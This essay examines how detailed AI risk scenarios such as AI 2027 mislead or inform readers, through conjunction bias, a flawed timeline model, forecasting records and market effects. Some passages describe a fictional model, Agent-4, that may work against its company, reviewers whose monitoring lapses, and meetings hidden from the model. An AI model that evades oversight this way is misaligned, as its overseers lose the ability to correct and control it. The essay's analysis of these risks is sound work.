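People who read or write a detailed scenario tend to overestimate how likely it is. Each added detail makes the events easier to picture but is also one more thing that has to come true. A researcher who trusts a single story too much may spend years on one route to a disaster and neglect the others.

### Ten likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will probably accept each one and may never notice that the whole story is unlikely. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the whole story would have only about a 35% chance.

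The danger in the story can still be likely, because other stories lead to it too. Suppose a company could lose control of its AI in 20 unrelated ways, each with a 2% chance. A scenario about any one of them would almost certainly not come true, but the chance that at least one of the 20 happens is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. This calculation assumes the routes are independent. If all 20 require AI that can do its own research, and there is a 10% chance of anyone building that, the chance that at least one happens can't be more than 10%.

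In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host suggested that many of the scenario's specific events are unlikely, but that any real future will also contain many unlikely events. Lifland thought this was about right. So before dismissing a scenario over one improbable detail, a critic has to ask whether the danger would remain without it. If China never stole OpenBrain's model, for example, OpenBrain would still have American rivals and a reason to hurry.

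### Experiments on detail and imagination

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on this in 1983. They described a woman called Linda in a way that made her sound like a feminist, then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

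Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that a Soviet invasion of Poland and the suspension of relations would both happen that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

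A more charitable explanation for the forecasters' answers is that those who read about Poland learned of a route to the suspension that the others may not have considered. In that case the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the extra detail helped to correct it, which is what scenario writers hope for. This can't explain the students' answers, because they saw both descriptions of Linda side by side. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but were a misleading way to judge how likely it was.

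A story can also make an outcome seem more likely without giving any reasons for it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other students did. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, also asking students to explain the imagined outcome made no difference.

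Later research found that imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem even more likely. Authors may go over the same events for a year, so they are more exposed to this effect than their readers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in a note, using the psychologists' term "simulation heuristic" for the tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely.

This affects how much to trust writers who report that a story changed their mind. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a possibility out sometimes makes it seem more plausible to him, because every step makes sense, and sometimes less, because he can't fix the plot holes. The loss of confidence is better evidence, since imagining the events should have made them seem more likely. The skeptic who wrote a story about gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected may have been partly swayed by imagining the events.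 But the skeptic also came away with a specific explanation for leaders' behavior, which other people can check.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on experts by asking them about the futures of Canada and Japan and having them work through specific ways each country might change. Dividing one broad possibility into several narrower ones in this way is called unpacking. For example, an expert might first give Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. Asked separately about a breakup after a referendum, an economic crisis or a constitutional dispute, the same expert might find each plausible enough to give it 15%, for a total of 45%, without learning anything new.

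Tetlock's experts similarly gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the "foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas and readily consider alternatives. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but their openness to alternatives, usually an advantage, became a weakness when he gave them many possibilities to consider.

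Leaving a possibility out makes it seem less likely. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the main reasons, people should have added the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they added very little of it. Someone who reads five scenarios may therefore give too much probability to all five and almost none to a sixth that nobody wrote.

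### The argument over AI 2027's timeline model

Numbers can also make a story more convincing. *AI 2027* came with research supplements and computer simulations. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) suspected that this combination was why people took the story so seriously, and went through the code that estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder.

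One version of the model extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, with about 40% of the weight on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity in less than four years. This is true for any starting task length, even a nanosecond.

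The authors had not tested the model against past data, and when titotal ran it backward, it fitted badly. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the authors had estimated that AI tools were speeding it up by only 3–30%. The critique also shows six curves that someone could defend by choosing which of the 11 data points to trust. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives in less than a year, in about ten years, or never.

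*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejects most of the criticism but admits that a bug caused much of the poor fit. Fixing the mistakes titotal found moved the model's median date by nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the AI 2027 team, these fixes moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

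The authors still defend a curve that is faster than exponential, and say they should have given it more weight. They argue that long tasks mostly require the same planning skills, so an AI may need to learn less to go from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year ones than from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones. They also argue that the alternative to a flawed model is "vibes", and that a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by someone else, finds titotal suitably uncertain about the technology but too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

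The authors are right that people have to plan around some estimate, even if they never write it down. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is already assuming something about AI. But if fixing errors could nearly halve the 55%, readers shouldn't have put much trust in the original figure, however sophisticated the graphs looked.

The critique addresses the scenario's date but not its plot. A company could still misuse a secret model in 2035, and the main practical difference would be how soon anyone needs to prepare. For researchers choosing between several neglected risks, that timing may matter most.

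### Risks that make poor plots

Writers may also pass over a risk because it makes a dull story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this good-story bias. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Few people would enjoy such a film, so this kind of extinction may seem less realistic than an invasion that heroes fight off. Bostrom suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

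*AI 2027* has spies, a whistleblower and a committee whose vote decides whether humanity survives. All of these could exist in reality, but they are also what a thriller needs. A slower risk is that electricity companies let AI run their control rooms, and over 15 years the engineers who could run them by hand retire. This risk involves no villain or decisive month, and a writer working through 2027 would have little reason to mention it, since nothing would have gone wrong yet.

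The evidence that this bias affects AI scenarios is only suggestive. Kokotajlo's 2021 story depicted propaganda more dramatically than his earlier analysis, which was closer to the truth. But Christiano and Critch both wrote early stories about slow loss of control, so writers can build a plot around a gradual danger. To measure the bias, researchers could compare risks drawn from scenarios with risks drawn from ordinary lists, and see what share of each would take more than ten years to do serious harm.

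The fact that a risk would make a good film also doesn't mean it is unlikely. In 2021, an unreleased AI model breaking into a real company during a test would have sounded like something a writer had added for drama.

### Forecasts that were too slow

On the speed of AI, most forecasters who don't use detailed stories did worse than those who do, the opposite of what we might expect if such stories lead people to overestimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

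| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
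| $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | An apparent solution to one in September 2026, then a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November |

Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because events moved at 70–90% of its pace. Forecasters, however, correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far.

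These results are a good answer to anyone who dismissed fast AI progress because *AI 2027* sounded like science fiction. The full plot is unlikely because many separate events would all have to happen, but a reader who correctly rejects most of it could still be badly wrong about how fast AI will develop.

But the results can't show that writing a story improves forecasts. Todd compared benchmark scores and revenue, which the scenario mostly projected from trends, and didn't score the thefts, votes and betrayals. Company leaders also did well without publishing detailed scenarios, though they had inside information. And Todd didn't need a story to notice his own main errors, which he says he corrected by the end of 2025. He had hedged between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and had misread benchmark scores, on which going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from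 10% to 20%.

The forecasts weren't independent tests, either. Progress sped up after 2024, and anyone who expected that to continue would do well on most rows of the table. *AI 2027* still predicted somewhat faster progress overall than occurred, and Carroll's experiments suggest its authors would err in that direction. A vivid story may have brought people who had expected very little progress closer to the truth by making rapid progress seem likelier, but it could have raised their estimates just as much if progress had stalled.

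The new data also can't settle the argument about the model's curve. In February 2025, the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. If that length had doubled every seven months, as in METR's long-term trend, it would have reached only an hour by April 2026. Doubling every four months would have brought it to just under three hours, and so would the curve that titotal criticized, without counting any extra speed-up from AI research. These last two curves agree so far, but the one titotal criticized goes to infinity around the end of 2028.

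### What might correct the bias

The most common advice is to write several scenarios, but experiments on this have produced conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges around forecasts, such as a company's market share, after using scenarios. He thought one bias was offsetting another, because vivid stories made extreme outcomes seem more likely to people who had been too sure of one forecast. His study had no control group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek, who used a control group, found that scenarios made psychology students more confident in 50-year forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate.

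Phadnis and colleagues found that using several scenarios did not change transport experts' confidence on average, but in one workshop about 70% of their individual judgments changed. Using several scenarios can therefore change many judgments without making people more cautious overall.

Tetlock's results suggest adding a rule that the probabilities of competing scenarios sum to 100%, with a share for "none of these". The scenarios should also have different causes. Five stories that begin with China stealing a model all depend on the same theft, though they may feel like five reasons to worry. *Scenario planning* describes guidelines that recommend choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability and listing early signs of each. Listing early signs is useful for any scenario, but requiring roughly equal probabilities would be a mistake when looking for neglected risks, because it would exclude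 an unlikely catastrophe.

Keeping probabilities outside the narrative lets people estimate them before the story influences their judgment. The best estimators would be people who haven't read it. The *AI 2027* team did some of this by asking FutureSearch for an independent estimate. People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they think about numbers of cases, so it may also help to ask, "Out of 100 futures in which China steals the model, in how many does the US respond with cyberattacks?" Nobody seems to have tested this on a long scenario.

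There is even less evidence about marking confidence levels. Many readers of *AI 2027* missed the explanation that 2027 wasn't the authors' median date, so a general note is probably not enough. Authors could label each important step as based on a trend, a best guess, or added to move the story forward. They could also mark the steps that the ending depends on, so that critics don't spend time arguing about the rest.

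Among these corrections, outside criticism has the best record, at least for *AI 2027*. Hundreds of people reviewed the scenario before publication, but titotal and Johnson later found errors that moved the model's median by about two years, and the authors paid them $500 each. They could find the errors because *AI 2027* had published its code. Critics of a plot have no code to run, so they need to know how an intelligence agency or a company board would behave.

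No experiment has tested a deliberately dull version of a scenario, but writing one takes little effort. The author keeps the danger and removes the dramatic events. In a dull *AI 2027*, nobody steals a model or leaks a memo. The monitoring reports on Agent-4 get longer each week, the reviewers start reading only the summaries, and in October a manager approves the next training run because the last four went well. If the story still leads to a loss of control, the danger doesn't depend on the theft or the leak. If it doesn't, the author knows which dramatic event the argument depends on and can estimate how likely that event is.

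titotal has written something close to this. His *Slopworld*, which he entered in the AI Futures Project's contest for alternative scenarios, is about the harm done by mediocre AI that people rely on anyway. He says it isn't a forecast. The project recommends it all the same, as a way to understand what a critic of *AI 2027* expects instead.

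## Publishing a scenario and what attention it brings

A scenario can make a risk less neglected even if it contains nothing new. A few specialists may have understood a danger for years while the people who could fund work on it or legislate against it have never heard of it. Other specialists may have missed it too. When the AI Futures Project asked for donations in 2025, it wrote that people trying to make advanced AI go well often underestimated the impact of internal deployment. METR had already published its warning about unreleased models that January.

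### From a website to the vice president

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, according to its authors, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. A San Francisco bar played a version of the site at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour", so at least some of the audience was already interested in the subject.

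Many people probably heard the story secondhand. 80,000 Hours retold it in a roughly half-hour video, *We're not ready for superintelligence*, and reports that video adaptations have had millions of views. In China, two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried an article with a headline that had AI taking over the world in 2027 and humans becoming "NPCs" (background characters in a video game) but left out the authors' doubts about the date.

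The story also reached the White House. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo for a New York Times podcast. The 80,000 Hours video includes a clip of a politician telling an interviewer that he is worried about AI and has read "the paper of the guy that you had on". This was evidently Vice President JD Vance, whom Douthat interviewed a few days after Kokotajlo. According to *AI Futures Project*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, Vance reportedly raised the scenario's warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI. Few scenarios can be traced so clearly to a senior official, but the evidence shows only that Vance read it and talked about it. Showing that it changed a policy would require finding a decision that he or his staff made differently as a result.

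### Money, careers and research

The clearest effect of *AI 2027* on funding was to help the AI Futures Project, which produced it, raise money. By September 2025 the group had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, and another $3.05 million from private donors. Its fundraising appeal presented *AI 2027* as its main achievement, though some of these donors might have backed the same team anyway because of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. The money also paid for more scenarios and exercises, which is different from funding work on the dangers they describe.

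A smaller grant is better documented. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced funding for 42 of 654 applicants, including $30,000 for scenario work aimed at the European Union. The passage about this grant, copied in Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project*, includes the phrase "encouraged by the reception of the AI 2027 scenario". According to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, the grant was for basic modeling tools and a dashboard to track the scenarios. The influence of *AI 2027* is documented here, though Alexander, who runs the grants, had also helped to write it.

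Two people told the AI Futures Project that its tabletop exercise had led them to change careers. By then the project had run about 35 games with 8 to 14 players each, or roughly 280 to 490 places in total. Other players may have changed careers without telling the project.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda left a more specific comment under the appeal. He expected slower progress than the authors did, but wrote that the scenario had made him more aware of some important considerations, such as whether an AI will try to align its successor with its own goals. The idea wasn't new, but the scenario raised its priority for an expert, which is roughly what reducing neglect means.

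### A scenario that investors read

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. By then, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the stock market has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, because AI works as well as its makers hoped. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers stop spending, sales fall, and companies under pressure cut more jobs. The authors call output that nobody earns wages from "Ghost GDP", because it appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy.

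The social media post that launched Citrini's scenario had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Citrini already had a following among investors because it had picked out AI and weight-loss drugs early.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1% on Monday, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* blamed the scenario, but investors had other worries, including President Trump's latest tariff increase. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reports that IBM's shares fell 13% after Anthropic announced new features for its coding product. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) describes a larger drop of 1.6% on February 12, when investors were already selling shares in companies that AI might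 hurt, before anyone had read the scenario.

Individual shares are better evidence of the scenario's effect than the index. Barchart's *Stocks finish sharply lower on trade uncertainty and AI disruption fears* lists falls of more than 8% for Capital One, 7% for American Express, 6% for DoorDash and 5% for Mastercard. A new coding tool doesn't obviously threaten a credit card company, and at least three of the four companies appear in the scenario. The scenario seems to have moved those shares and contributed something to the wider fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

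Investors sold on Monday even though the second sentence of the memo described it as "a scenario, not a prediction". Prices partly recovered on Tuesday, helped by Anthropic's statement that it planned to work with existing businesses.

### How economists answered

Most of the economists and strategists whom Claims Journal (2026) quotes were dismissive of the memo. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "an interesting piece of science fiction" and said it broke some of the basic accounting in economics. If AI produces more, somebody receives the income from it. Salman Ahmed of Fidelity International expected politicians to protect workers who lost their jobs to AI.

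Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the most detailed reply. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes it. The firm said that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. It argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies were using, and that if the price of computing power rose above the price of human labor for some task, a person would keep doing that task. For demand to collapse, wages would have to disappear and the owners of AI would have to spend almost none of their profits. Josh Barro argued more simply in his newsletter, Very Serious, that at 10.2% unemployment most people still have jobs, and that in the scenario they also pay less for what they buy.

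Citrini had offered the scenario as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and some of these replies only show that it is unlikely. One reader wondered why the government wouldn't just send people money. Another answered that even if officials had a 95% chance of getting the response right, the memo was about the other 5%. A milder version of the scenario needs no collapse. In early industrial Britain, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, which economists call Engels' pause. Robert Allen, who named it, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s.

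Within days, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) took up the scenario's mechanism in an academic paper, *The AI Layoff Trap*. They cite the memo for the idea that the spiral has no natural brake, and ask why companies would keep automating when they can foresee the fall in demand. An example with their illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and AI can do the job for $30,000, so automating it saves $70,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated loses only $3,500 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31,500.

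In the model, these ten companies automate up to 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximize their combined profits, even if all of them foresee the result. A basic income for everyone wouldn't help, because each company would still save $70,000. A tax of $31,500 per automated job would remove the problem.

The model is a partial answer to Citadel's point about profits. With these numbers, owners would have to spend half their income on their own industry's products to make up for the lost demand. But the model covers only one industry, and money owners spend elsewhere is still income for somebody. The authors expect an economy with many industries to be worse off, since layoffs in each one reduce sales in the others, though they haven't modeled this. They also say displacement so far has been too small to test the theory.

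### An old fear with new borrowers

The memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* was written to model a scenario that was "relatively underexplored", according to OODA Loop's copy of the preface. Its basic fear, that machines will displace workers, goes back to David Ricardo in 1821, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who also cite work from 2015 on robots and demand. A year before the memo, Kulveit and colleagues had described businesses losing their reason to serve people without wages.

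Citrini and Shah added the risk to lenders. Banks consider well-paid office workers their safest borrowers, so a wave of layoffs among them would affect a $13 trillion mortgage market in which lenders had not priced in such layoffs. Private funds have also lent billions to software companies whose customers might use AI to build their own tools instead. This analysis seems to make the risk more specific, although banking analysts may well have identified it first. It also suggests that a regulator could ask banks, in an ordinary year, how much of their mortgage lending depends on jobs that AI can do.

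The memo's influence after February is easy to exaggerate. The AI layoffs paper is dated March 2, eight days after the memo, and has a long appendix of proofs, so its authors had probably started work before they read the memo. In July hundreds of economists signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). One of the organizers, Erik Brynjolfsson, had been publishing on AI and jobs for years. Unless a signatory mentions the scenario, the timing alone doesn't show that the memo influenced the statement. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reports that later that month Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, still saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market.

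### One victim or many

An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia gives some idea of why stories attract attention. Researchers wrote two short stories about each of several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story was about a particular victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. Each participant rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

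Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after the versions with a victim. Readers also found these versions more vivid, and the researchers attributed the difference to vividness based on their analysis. The story that worked best was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports.

The statistically significant difference may have been small, because with about 900 people reading each type of story, a tenth of a standard deviation would have been enough. People may also report more concern because they have just read a story about a danger and been asked again, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the overall rise. The researchers measured worry, not understanding. By this standard, *AI 2027* isn't especially well designed to frighten people, because nearly everyone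 dies in one ending and the reader doesn't get to know any of them.

The nerve agent result is useful for neglected risks because it means a danger that hasn't happened yet can compete for attention with ones that have, provided that someone describes a victim. It is also a little alarming, because the same would presumably be true of a danger that can't happen.

### Arguing about the date

If a scenario includes a date, critics may focus on it and ignore the rest. In its first round-up of reactions, the *AI 2027* team answered six critics, four of whom mainly disputed the speed of progress or the timeline model. One of them, Azeem Azhar, calculated that tariffs could make an advanced data center 15–17% more expensive. The team replied that the computation used for the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% setback is a delay of about six weeks, which makes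 no difference to whether a company should keep using a model that may be working against it.

Wei Dai more usefully asked why Agent-4 would do nothing while the company gathered evidence against it and cut off its shared memory. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might have made its decision out of Agent-4's sight. A real company could apply the second answer by planning such a meeting so that its models can't read the minutes.

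The authors wanted to get people "talking specifics about why they disagree", as Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*. A date makes that easier and also allows bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, risked $800 to win $100 by betting that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

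A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time will also tend to place events too early. In a rival story that *AI 2027* prompted, a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The *AI 2027* team replied that if each of these had a 30% chance, none would belong in a most-likely story, but at least one would probably happen. Writers who know this could put a later date on the cover than the one in the plot. Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which is honest but too long for a headline.

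When a scenario's predicted date slips, people may stop listening, including to others who warned of the same danger without giving a date. Nobody seems to have measured this. The team's forecasts moved later and then back toward 2027, so a reader who dismissed the scenario in January 2026 would have dismissed it too soon. The team has published its grades and revisions, which at least lets readers see whether the errors are getting worse.

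The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* avoids depending on one date. It warns policymakers against betting on a single outcome and recommends 20 policy options that do well in all five of its scenarios. That is probably better advice for a government than a scenario tied to one date, but it seems unlikely that members of the public would play it as a game.

### Risks without a story, and races with one

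Attention to one danger may come at the expense of others. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, accuses policymakers of "obsessing over science fiction" while ignoring slow harms that are already happening. Officials do have limited time, and they could easily overlook a risk that doesn't make a good story. But the charge needs evidence that they would otherwise have spent that time on the slow harms. Slow and ordinary harms can also be turned into stories. The experiment produced stories about facial recognition, and the Citrini memo drew a huge audience to unemployment and mortgage defaults.

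The most serious risk is that a story about a race could encourage one. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model and stays two months behind the US. The 80,000 Hours video has viewers imagine sitting on the committee and choosing whether to keep using Agent-4 or "slow down, reassess the dangers, and risk China taking the lead". An official who already believes the US must win may remember the theft and the two-month gap better than the ending in which winning doesn't help. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players drew opposite lessons from the same facts, depending on what they had feared beforehand.

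The authors can reply that the race ending kills nearly everyone, including the winners, which should discourage racing. They have also since published *AI 2040*, the cooperative plan that the AI Futures Project presents as what should happen instead. But that came 15 months later, and people who saw only a video or a headline in 2025 may never hear about it. Researchers could test the worry cheaply by having officials read either the race ending or both endings, and asking them before and after how much they would spend to stay ahead of China.
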